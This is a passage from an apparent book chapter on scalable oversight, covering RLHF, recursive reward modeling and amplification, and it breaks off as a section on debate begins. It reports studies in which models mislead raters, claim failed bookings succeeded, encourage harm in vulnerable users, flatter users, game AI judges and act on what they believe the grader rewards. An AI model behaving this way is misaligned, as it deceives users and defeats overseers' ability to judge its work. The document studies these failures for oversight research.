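In the best-known experiment on misled raters, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human approval while barely improving correctness. For one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, and with the one trained on human judgments of similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. For a programming task, people in a pilot study typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. When they instead trained models on true correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

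A later re-examination makes this weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the passage questions never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw only the start of each passage, which they estimated was too little to answer about 87 percent of the questions. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could gain reward only by arguing well for a guess.

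Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with full passages for both models, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. Part of the difference came from the newer model and the reasoning. When they cut the passages again but kept those changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human checkers. Wen and colleagues told them that the limits on information were deliberate, because real evaluators often cannot check everything either. That fairly describes the official who cannot inspect the soil under an embankment. But a capable planning AI might have information about the soil, whereas the model in the experiment had no way of finding the right answer. The original results therefore show what training rewards when neither the model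 nor the evaluator can find the right answer, and they probably overstate the effect when the AI can.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern with AI judges that could see the whole problem. Wang trained small models on school mathematics against judges that read each solution but had no answer key. With a mid-sized judge, acceptance of the larger model's answers to new problems rose from 69 to 90 percent, while its accuracy fell from 61 to 59 percent. Training the same model on an answer key raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so it was capable of improving. In one accepted solution, every step was correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A stronger judge was harder to fool but still accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. A human rater who checked the addition would easily catch that error, so these results are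 weak evidence about human raters. They do show that approval can diverge from accuracy even when the judge isn't missing information.

Training on approval can also reward statements that mislead without being false. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to create a false impression).

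### Users who reward the wrong behavior

Besides using paid annotators, companies can train on their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small safety-trained chatbot on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, and users gave the chatbot poor ratings if it admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, modeled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

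The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to tell them apart, encouraging harmful behavior in the vulnerable users and giving the rest appropriate advice. Ideal training allows this because its formula gives the best distribution of responses to each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals that a user is vulnerable, the disapproval of the other 98 percent does not protect that user.

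This targeting also hid the problem from standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, where the chatbot trained with users of whom 2 percent were vulnerable looked no different from the original. Some countermeasures made the behavior subtler. When a second AI removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking.

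All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. The booking assistant misled users about what had happened but did not change their wish for a ticket. Many of the therapy users already wanted to do something harmful, and the chatbot learned to go along with them. Neither result shows that an AI can change a person's values, and an experiment with simulated users could hardly show that.

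A milder version appeared in a real product the following year. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

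OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the training. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter summary of the company's account, the automated tests missed the problem, and some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". But when OpenAI showed different versions to different groups of users, users rated the update higher, which persuaded the company to release it. Users' ratings had influenced the model, and its flattery then earned the ratings that appeared to confirm its quality. OpenAI has described a likely cause but has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the new reward. The episode also doesn't show that users' standards had changed. Many complained within days, which suggests that an immediate thumbs-up can differ a good deal from a considered opinion of the product.

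### Models that act on what they believe the grader wants

An AI can drift towards persuasive answers because such answers scored well before, without representing the person or program that judges it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning also produces models that work out what the grader (the automated process that scores their outputs during training) rewards and act on it. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

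A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave alike as long as the developers and the grader want the same thing. To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers trained two copies of each saved version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the developers and the grader disagree. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

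The early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version was honest mainly when it believed that the grader would reward honesty, even though the company's leaders supposedly wanted the task completed in that condition. The researchers found a similar trend in coding style choices where neither option is better, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. The models' responses to disagreements that did not involve the grader changed much less over the same training run.

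The experiment tested unreleased versions of one model, mostly on programming, and the researchers had planted the beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that the invented documents favored one side in ways they did not notice. Still, the result bears on Leike and colleagues' hope that fresh feedback will expose an exploit. A model that has drifted towards misleading maps will keep producing them after officials learn to spot them, until new ratings train it to stop. But a model that tracks its grader could change its maps as soon as it learned what the officials had started to check. The experiment used an automated grader, so it does not show whether a model would do the same with a human rater.

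## Recursive reward modeling: verdicts formed with AI assistance

An official who rates flood plans cannot inspect the soil or check the drainage calculations, so recursive reward modeling gives these jobs to AI assistants. The official may then reach better verdicts, but those verdicts depend on AI by design. The proposal therefore requires assistants that do not share the errors or interests of the AI being trained, and an official who can tell good help from bad.

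### How one AI helps to train the next

Leike and colleagues describe a sequence of agents. Developers train the first, A_1, by ordinary reward modeling on a task that the user can judge alone. At each later step k, the user evaluates A_k with help from A_{k−1}, and developers use these evaluations to train A_k. A_{k−1} might summarize data, solve part of the problem or interpret A_k's internal workings. A_{k−1}'s task has to be simpler and narrower than A_k's.

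The main example is an AI that writes a fantasy novel. To rate one novel without help, the user would have to read the whole book. AI helpers could instead summarize the plot, trace the characters' development, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can judge whether the helpers do them well. The user then rates the novel using the helpers' reports.

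In the flood example, helpers can protect the official from being misled by the planning AI. If a map omits streets where the new walls would push the water, a helper can list them all. But the helper also learned from the official's approval. If officials preferred short, confident reports, training favored such reports, even about soil that the helper has misjudged. The official's weaknesses as a judge of helpers then affect the verdicts on plans. Helpers can also change the official's standard. If their reports have taught the official to discount losses that have no price, every later agent will be trained to meet the altered standard.

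The reports also have to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the outcome, the new agent might optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction. An official who receives reports on cost and safety but none on wildlife could approve a plan that drains every marsh. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose what to evaluate and another point out what the proposal omits.

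### The induction argument

Leike and colleagues compare the argument that every agent in the sequence is aligned, meaning that it acts as the user intends, to a mathematical proof by induction. The user can judge A_1 without help, so reward modeling makes A_1 aligned. If A_{k−1} is aligned, its help lets the user judge A_k well, and reward modeling makes A_k aligned too. The argument holds only if reward modeling works at each level and the accumulation of errors has a limit. They leave open whether the errors are limited in this way.

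In a proof by induction, the property passes from one step to the next intact. Alignment learned from data is only approximate, so the argument depends on what happens to small errors. As a simple model, suppose each level adds an error rate of 1 percent and passes on c times the error rate e of the level below:

e_k = c · e_{k−1} + 1%

If each level catches some of its helper's mistakes, so that c is 0.5, the error rate stays below 2 percent no matter how many levels there are. If c is 1.5, the error rate reaches 13 percent at the fifth level and 49 percent at the eighth. Leike and colleagues hope that ensembles of agents, or agents trained to look for mistakes, could make the process correct itself.

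In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule, under which oversight succeeds only if every step does. If ten steps each succeed 95 percent of the time, all ten would succeed only 60 percent of the time. Adding steps can still help, because each step then has to bridge a smaller gap in ability. They applied this rule to results from games between language models, including one in which a model hides a malicious flaw in a program and another inspects the code. For a gap in ability at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to win ten games in eleven, they estimated a 10 percent chance of successful oversight on the code task, even with the best number of steps. The estimate comes from simplified games and treats the steps as independent, though they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

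### The same error rate with independent and shared mistakes

Suppose the planning AI, A_2, judges whether the soil is firm or soft at 1,000 possible embankment sites, and a helper, A_1, checks each judgment. Each is wrong at 100 sites. The official cannot test the soil and approves a judgment whenever the two agree.

If the two systems' errors are independent, both are right at 810 sites and both are wrong at 10. The official approves 820 judgments, of which about 1.2 percent are wrong. If their errors are fully correlated, both are wrong at the same 100 sites. The official approves all 1,000 judgments, and 10 percent are wrong. The helper is 90 percent accurate in both cases, but in the correlated case it catches no errors. The systems also agree more often in that case, 100 percent of the time instead of 82, so the official may trust them more.

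For correlations in between, let p be the error rate of each system and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With p at 10 percent, a correlation of 0.2 leaves 28 shared errors among the 1,000 sites, and a correlation of 0.56 leaves 60.

Training could turn independent errors into shared ones. If the planning AI is rewarded for approval, it loses reward at the 90 sites where it was right and the helper was wrong, just as it does at the 90 sites where it alone was wrong. A planning AI that learned to win approval everywhere would agree with the helper everywhere, and so be wrong at all 100 sites where the helper was wrong. The official could prevent this by ordering a soil test whenever the two disagreed and rewarding whichever answer the test supported. Only the 10 shared errors would then remain. But the soil test is an independent label, which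 the city lacked in the first place, although it would now need one only for the disputed sites.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they chose among wrong options at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

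The same study used leading models' answers as the key for grading other models. A model used as a judge in this way overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked some of their right answers wrong. The underrating matters for recursive reward modeling, where each agent is supposed to surpass its helper. Agents trained on such grades could learn the helper's mistakes.

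*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend across 130 models, with more capable ones making more similar mistakes. Nine AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Strong models also gained more from training on a weaker supervisor's labels when the two had made different mistakes. These correlations do not prove that similarity caused the effects.

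Newer models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The three were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the paper's formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of the shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, which would make accurate judges appear to make the same errors.

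Choosing a different kind of helper may reduce the overlap, but it can also lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and weaker open ones, but a panel that mixed the two was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and another type of AI judge. None of these studies measured the correlation that matters most here, between the errors of a helper and those of the agent it had helped to train.

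### Helpers that are copies of the agent

Leike and colleagues suggest that developers might train all the agents together, so that each learns from the kind of work it will meet. The agents might share parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or even be copies of one agent in different roles. But if the planning AI learned from an outdated soil map, a copy of that AI would check the plan against the same map.

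Copies may also be lenient towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output than when it appeared in a fresh conversation. In one coding test, a working program got a higher rating than a broken one about 99 percent of the time in a fresh conversation, but 89 percent of the time when the model rated its code in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Developers can therefore reduce this bias by giving the helper a fresh conversation, but that would not correct the soil map.

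Two different models may not be independent if one has learned from the other. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama, then used the same three large models as judges. In two of the three pairings, the judges strongly favored the small model trained on their own text. The third pairing, of GPT-4o and Llama, showed almost no such bias.

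### Combining reports that share an assumption

The official also has to combine the helpers' reports into one verdict. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols, including recursive reward modeling, have no good way to do this when the uncertainties in the reports are correlated. In their example, ten research papers each offer evidence that a new AI is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

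Suppose the reader starts with even odds that the AI is safe, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is safe as if it is not. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance that the AI is unsafe to about 0.1 percent. If the ten results are always right or wrong together, they count as one, and the chance is 33 percent.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to AI agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and research that uses the same methods. Some of these links are easy to spot, but others can involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them are correlated. Measured correlation can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues constructed cases in which a subgroup of biased judges erred together, the measured correlation across the panel fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while its majority verdicts became less reliable. An official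 could ask an AI to pick out the few most important reports, but would then depend on the AI's judgment of which reports are important.

This objection is weaker when a single report can settle the matter. If the pumps cannot handle the expected flow, the plan fails whatever the other reports conclude. The objection is stronger when the official must weigh several favorable reports that all use the same old rainfall figures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task can still help, as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

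### What AI critics have achieved

One form of help is an AI critic that points out flaws in another model's work. In 2022, OpenAI published research on models that criticize their own outputs, and in 2024 it published research on critics that catch bugs in code. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists self-critique among the proposed ways for weaker systems to supervise stronger ones.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether people could judge critiques when the original work was too hard for them. Its first experiments used answers and critiques written by people. On school mathematics, people were right 66 percent of the time when they answered alone, 83 percent when they compared two other people's answers, and 91 percent when they also had two critiques of those answers. Extra effort accounts for much of the gain,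 since a majority vote of five separate answers reached 82 percent.

The researchers then gave people a Qwen model's answers and critiques on harder mathematics. People scored 44 percent alone and 69 percent after reading two of the model's answers, compared with 63 percent for the model itself. Most of the benefit came from seeing the answers, since adding the model's critiques raised people's score only to 70 percent, and a further level of critique lowered it to 66. When models did the critiquing without people, they rarely recovered if both answers they saw were wrong. In those cases, a Gemma model reached the right answer 14 percent of the time and a Qwen model 1 percent. These models were small by current standards, and the questions that produced two wrong answers were probably harder than average.

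Developers also have to decide what to reward a critic for. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics became more helpful when rewarded for improving another model's answers, but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its method trains both abilities. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a critique only if the stronger model then reaches the correct answer and the critique passes a relevance check. Both methods need tasks with known answers, but the official has no known answer to check a flood plan against.

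*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a training method for tasks without clear answers. A critic is rewarded only when its feedback identifies a real weakness and a particular model follows the advice and improves. The critic and the model take turns learning. This should make the advice usable, but the critic gets no reward for reporting a flaw that the model cannot fix, which the official would especially want to know about.

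### Helpers trained to oppose the agent

A natural reply to the worry about shared interests is to reward the helper for finding faults in the agent's work. Leike and colleagues make a related point with an analogy from logic. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for a plan x that the user would accept. With one helper, the task becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means that there is a plan x that the user would accept whatever response y the helper gives. If the helper looks for the response most likely to sink the plan, the user does not have to consider every possible objection. A helper that wanted the plan to pass would not make this search.

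*RLAC* (2025) tests this kind of opposition. In one experiment, a model wrote short biographies, a critic picked out a claim that was probably false, and a separate program checked it against Wikipedia. The critic earned reward if the claim was false, and the writer earned it otherwise. The share of correct facts rose from 65 to 89 percent. Another method, which checked every fact, reached 87 percent and needed more than five times as many checks. The writer and critic started as copies of the same model, so a shared origin did not prevent the critic from being useful when an outside source settled the disputes.

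Opposing the other system gives the helper a reason to report the errors it finds, but it does not supply missing knowledge. If both systems rely on the same outdated soil map, the opponent will find nothing to object to. An opponent might also learn to raise false objections that the official cannot dismiss. In RLAC, the outside check denies reward for a false objection, but in the city's case someone would have to drill at the site to check the objection.

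## Amplification: answers assembled by a human from AI answers

In reward modeling, the AI gets more reward when the official likes its work better. In amplification, the official writes an answer with the help of AI replies to smaller questions, and a new model learns to write the same answer. The new model gets no reward for changing the official's mind, but the answer it copies reflects what earlier models told the official.

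### One round of amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the current model X, and write Amplify^H(X) for the team that H forms with several copies of X. Suppose H is the official, and the question is which defences the city should build. The official first asks how high the river could rise, and a copy of X answers 4.2 meters. The official can use that answer to choose the next question, perhaps what an embankment of that height would cost. After a fixed number of these smaller questions, the official answers the original one. Supervised learning then trains X to give that final answer directly.

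At first X answers at random, so the official is effectively working alone. Once X can answer simple questions, the official can combine its replies into slightly better answers, which X then learns to give. If every question splits into five, an answer built on four levels of questions can draw on replies to 5^4 = 625 of the simplest questions, although the official never handles more than five replies at a time. Christiano and colleagues hope the final model will approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

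To reduce the burden on the person, developers train a second model, H′, to predict which questions the person asks and how the person combines the replies. H′ then generates the data that train X. The person's choices are the only standard for a good answer. In the paper's example, the person compares two designs for a transit system and has to decide how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. X is supposed to learn such value judgments along with the technical work. Because X's replies keep changing, developers have to keep updating H′ on the person's latest decisions. If a year of reading X's replies has changed how much a flooded home matters to the official, H′ will learn the new weighting.

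The paper tested the procedure on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and used a short program in place of the person. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. X needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of solved problems. The experiments show that the cycle can be stable, but they can't show whether X would influence a person's judgment, because the program has no beliefs or values to influence.

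### Whose answers affect the label

Everitt and colleagues draw one round as a causal influence diagram. The old model, X_k, answers the smaller questions with A_1, A_2 and so on. The user combines these into Â, a best guess at the answer to the original question. The new model, X_{k+1}, gives its own answer A, and its reward depends on how well A matches Â:

A_i → Â → reward ← A

No path runs from A to Â, so Â is an independent label for the new model, like the word "bus" that a volunteer attached to a photograph. X_{k+1} cannot gain by flattering the official, because its answer has no effect on what the official wrote.

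The old model's answers affect the label. If X_k had put the highest river level at 3.5 meters instead of 4.2, the official might have chosen lower embankments. But X_k had already earned its reward in the previous round, by matching a label that its predecessor had helped shape. So each model influences its successor's reward, not its own.

The diagram simplifies by treating the generations as separate models. Christiano and colleagues train a single model continuously and use a slightly older, averaged version of it to answer the smaller questions, so X's replies today affect the labels X will learn from later. Supervised learning still moves X only towards the current label and does not reward it for making later labels easier to match. A model that had somehow acquired goals beyond the current answer could use its replies to influence those later labels. The diagram would not show this,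 because it assumes an agent that pursues only its own reward.

### What later generations inherit

Suppose the first model learned from old planning reports to describe the riverside district as low-value land. The official reads this description in several replies and writes an answer that leaves the district unprotected. The second model learns that answer, and when the official later asks it which areas could safely flood, it names the same district. The slant has passed from the old reports to the official and on to the second model, even though neither model gained anything from it.

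Experiments can partly answer whether such a slant grows over generations. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each generation to imitate text written by the previous one. The traits usually faded or held steady, and with enough data one lasted for at least 20 generations without growing. Growth was rare and fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples of it, but with 26 examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth generation.

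The traits grew more reliably when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own recent outputs to those of the original model. When each generation started from the original model, the growth mostly stopped. Developers using amplification could take the same precaution, though a fresh model would still learn any slant in the labels. The experiments also had no person between generations. An official might notice the slant and correct it, or adopt it and express it more strongly.

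Imitation can also involve a hidden reward. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) studies models that learn from selected outputs of earlier models, and argues that the selection acts as an implicit reward that developers may find hard to control. Suppose officials review the assembled answers and developers train only on those that pass. Even though nobody calculates a score, answers that win approval will become more common, including those that win it by misleading the officials.

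### When evaluation replaces imitation

Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments, but suspected that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the amplified human and train the model X to maximize it. This is probably because one model may be unable to reproduce a large team's work but able to find a different answer that the team would rate highly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) lists the two methods as separate proposals, approval-based amplification and *imitative amplification*, which it defines as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who answers with access to that model.

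Under the approval-based method, the official and the assistants read X's answer and score it. X's answer can then affect X's reward through the official's beliefs, so X again has an incentive to influence those beliefs. This method closely resembles recursive reward modeling.

The difference can be large even when the official rarely makes mistakes. Suppose one in 1,000 of the official's assembled answers contains an error that makes the answer more appealing. A perfect imitator repeats the error at the same rate. Suppose developers then train the imitator on the official's scores, and the flawed answers score three points higher than the rest. In the idealized formula for reward modeling, training multiplies the relative weight of the flawed answers by e^(3β). At β = 1 they make up 2 percent of the new model's answers, and at β = 3 they make up 89 percent.

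Selection can still occur under imitation, because the official can also run a search. If the official asks the assistants for 200 plans and picks the one that looks best, the winner may be the plan whose faults are hardest to see, and X will learn to produce plans like it. The label is still independent of the new model's answer, but the search now selects for the official's errors. The official can adapt the search to the case, such as by comparing only five plans or excluding any that rely on untested soil. Reinforcement learning does not include this case-by-case judgment about when to stop, so designers have to set its limits in advance.

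### Limiting what the overseer reads

Even if the AI has no incentive to influence the official, its reply could contain something that misleads the official or changes their values. William Saunders distinguishes two versions of amplification that differ in how much such material reaches a person. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has 15 minutes to a day for each task and can read as much as that time allows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer sees only short messages from a limited set and passes longer material to other copies without reading it.

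A low-bandwidth official would never read the flood plan. The official might be asked whether the plan stored under one label assumes a higher river than the record stored under another. The official would ask one assistant for the height in the plan and another for the height in the record, then compare the two numbers. No one would read the whole of a paragraph written to frighten or flatter the reader.

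This matters because amplification uses many copies of the same overseer. Suppose each reading of a long document has a one-in-10,000 chance of persuading the reader to sabotage the work. Across 10,000 independent readings, the chance that at least one reader is persuaded is about 63 percent, and the first corrupted copy could write messages that corrupt others. If the set of possible messages is small enough, developers could check the overseer's response to each one in advance, and could even replace the overseer with a table of those responses.

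The table also shows a drawback of the restriction. Suppose an experienced engineer can look at a whole map and sense where the water will go, but cannot explain how. If the map is split into small squares, the engineer can't use that skill. *Universality and Security Amplification* gives a similar example, which Christiano credits to the researcher Wei Dai. A person may have learned to translate French from many examples without being able to break the skill into steps. If no translator sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the system may only be able to recommend a dictionary.

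Christiano accepts this loss and hopes that the restricted overseer, copied many times, could still reason well enough to consult human experts and other outside sources. For that to work, people would have to spell out much of their reasoning before training begins. A high-bandwidth overseer can rely on common sense that nobody has written down, so evidence that people can solve problems in 15-minute pieces does not show that they could solve them in two-word messages.

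### Making the group harder to attack

Christiano's post develops the low-bandwidth idea into *security amplification*, which combines agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. An attack here means a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. Extra copies protect against random lapses, but not against an argument that would persuade every copy. If each agent goes wrong on one day in a million, a large group is very unlikely to contain two corrupted members.

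The post measures the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person inventing queries at random, by a wide mix of well-meaning methods, would produce Q. With logarithms to base 10, a query that comes up once in 100 million tries has a complexity of 8. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k_0 the complexity below which queries are too simple to split. If k_0 is less than k_A, the group can keep splitting a dangerous query until every piece is simpler than the simplest attack. No member then meets an attack, and a group made of such groups should be harder still to attack.

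The pieces become simpler only if each reveals little about the question it came from. Someone who sees only "When did this happen?" cannot tell whether the original question was about the Great Depression or the Spanish flu. Christiano estimates that if a question splits into 16 parts, each part has to leave out about five bits about the original question, enough to leave 32 equally likely candidates for what it was.

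He thinks people could test whether simple queries are safe. Ten people each writing a query every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and by deliberately looking for attacks they might learn as much as from 100 million (10^8) random queries. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random queries contained no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. For comparison, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^8 two-word phrases and 10^28 seven-word phrases.

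These are intuitions, and Christiano expected someone to find a better definition of complexity. He later concluded that this way of splitting queries could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. One difficulty is an argument that convinces a person, then a second person who reviews only a list of its steps, and so on at every further level of review. He wasn't sure whether such an argument would count as manipulation or simply be a good argument.

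A group can also go wrong when every member cooperates. One copy, asked what residents want, might answer "low costs", and another might then design the plan that keeps costs lowest. Each did what it was asked, but together they optimized a crude summary of the residents' wishes. To avoid this, the overseer has to know which ways of splitting a question are dangerous, and filtering messages does not give the overseer that knowledge.

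### Whose values need protection

Christiano separates two human roles in amplification. Trainers teach the AI to reason and to help others, and he imagines an engineer at a technology company doing this. Users are the people whose wishes the finished AI serves, such as the official and the city's residents. Developers can select trainers, teach them about manipulation and restrict what they read, but they cannot replace the users, who have to read the AI's advice and live with the results.

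Wei Dai has raised two problems that mostly concern these users. The first is that an AI could corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them, even at their own request. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and a deliberate search can find inputs that make them fail badly. Wei Dai expects human values to have similar weak points, because people formed them in a limited range of circumstances. A helpful AI could take people outside that range by giving them sudden power, irresistible entertainment or wrong but highly persuasive moral arguments. In looking for whatever people most want, it would in effect be searching for the inputs on which their values fail.

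The second problem is deliberate manipulation by other people's AI systems. Many AI systems will probably serve different owners, or no one. An owner can benefit from changing other people's values, even if those people lose more than the owner gains. Wei Dai argues that attackers have the advantage because they can easily check whether the target has accepted the new values. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a reliable test for that. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, but they would then lose conversations that might improve their values.

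Neither problem depends on the incentive that imitation removes. In the first, the AI changes the user's standard without being rewarded for it, and in the second, someone else's system has the incentive. The earlier experiment with simulated Old Bailey trials supports the claim about measurement, because one number, the juror's stated probability of conviction, was enough to train a persuader.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that people resemble machine learning systems so closely. People can reason explicitly about unfamiliar situations and notice when their intuitions may be unreliable, and this has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Wei Dai accepts that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can err in the same direction, as happens in cults. On the second problem, Shah would rather prevent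 a contest between AI systems than try to make defense easier than attack. Wei Dai replies that AI systems might agree to cooperate, but the agreement would reflect the balance of power, which may already favor owners with simple goals.

Christiano agrees that some inputs make people behave badly and that reasoning well about one's own values is much harder than manipulating someone else's values. He disagrees mainly about priorities. He works on making AI systems try to do what their users want, and expects later AI systems to do most of the research on protecting human values. He concedes that a lot of damage could occur before then, and suggests that people could reduce it by studying what corrupts values, building AI that helps users clarify what they want, and setting safer defaults in technologies that might manipulate users. How reassuring his position is depends on whether AI learns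 to help people reflect before it learns to manipulate them. Designers could also consult a prediction of what people would have said without AI influence, if they could make that prediction reliable.

### Tests and revivals of decomposition

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition with people, but partly reversed the roles. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People answered the parts on which it was least confident, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and 10 on factual searches, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the test set had only 122 questions across eight datasets.

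On three tests of spotting deception, splitting the task did not help. The model split each conversation into smaller questions about its subject, such as gardening advice, and none of them covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. An AI that chooses the smaller questions can therefore affect the verdict without misleading anyone about the answers. If nobody asks the official which homes the new walls would endanger, the official may never think about it.

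The study is less clear about how the AI's answers affected people. It reports that splitting the task did not make them rely too heavily on the AI. But they saw the AI's proposed answers according to its description of the method, and did not see them according to its results section.

Some parts of a task may be nearly as hard to judge as the whole. Bowkis and colleagues note that oversight proposals such as amplification assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgment on each part. Their counterexample is judging how relevant a particular experiment is to whether a new AI is scheming. Experts may disagree, and a mistaken judgment could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

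Engineers have meanwhile revived decomposition as a way to make models more capable. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, finds that human-designed steps suit tasks with a known procedure, such as software development, but are too rigid to adapt to each new input. Language models can often break tasks down themselves. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), a large open model produced usable decompositions in most cases, though weaker models were less dependable. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) combines decomposition with distillation: a model determines when to pass parts of a long prompt to further model calls, and the researchers trained a small model on filtered records of a much larger one doing this.

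These systems keep the structure of amplification but have the AI do the splitting and combining instead of a person. In Christiano and colleagues' design, the standard came only from that person's choices. A city that let the AI do both jobs would have to apply its standard elsewhere, most likely by having the official judge the finished plan, which could then directly influence the official's verdict.

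## Debate: verdicts that the AI is meant to influence

When amplification trains by imitation, the model in training cannot affect the answer it has to match. Debate instead rewards two AI systems for persuading the human judge, and relies on the competition between them to make their combined influence favor the truth.

### The game and its central claim

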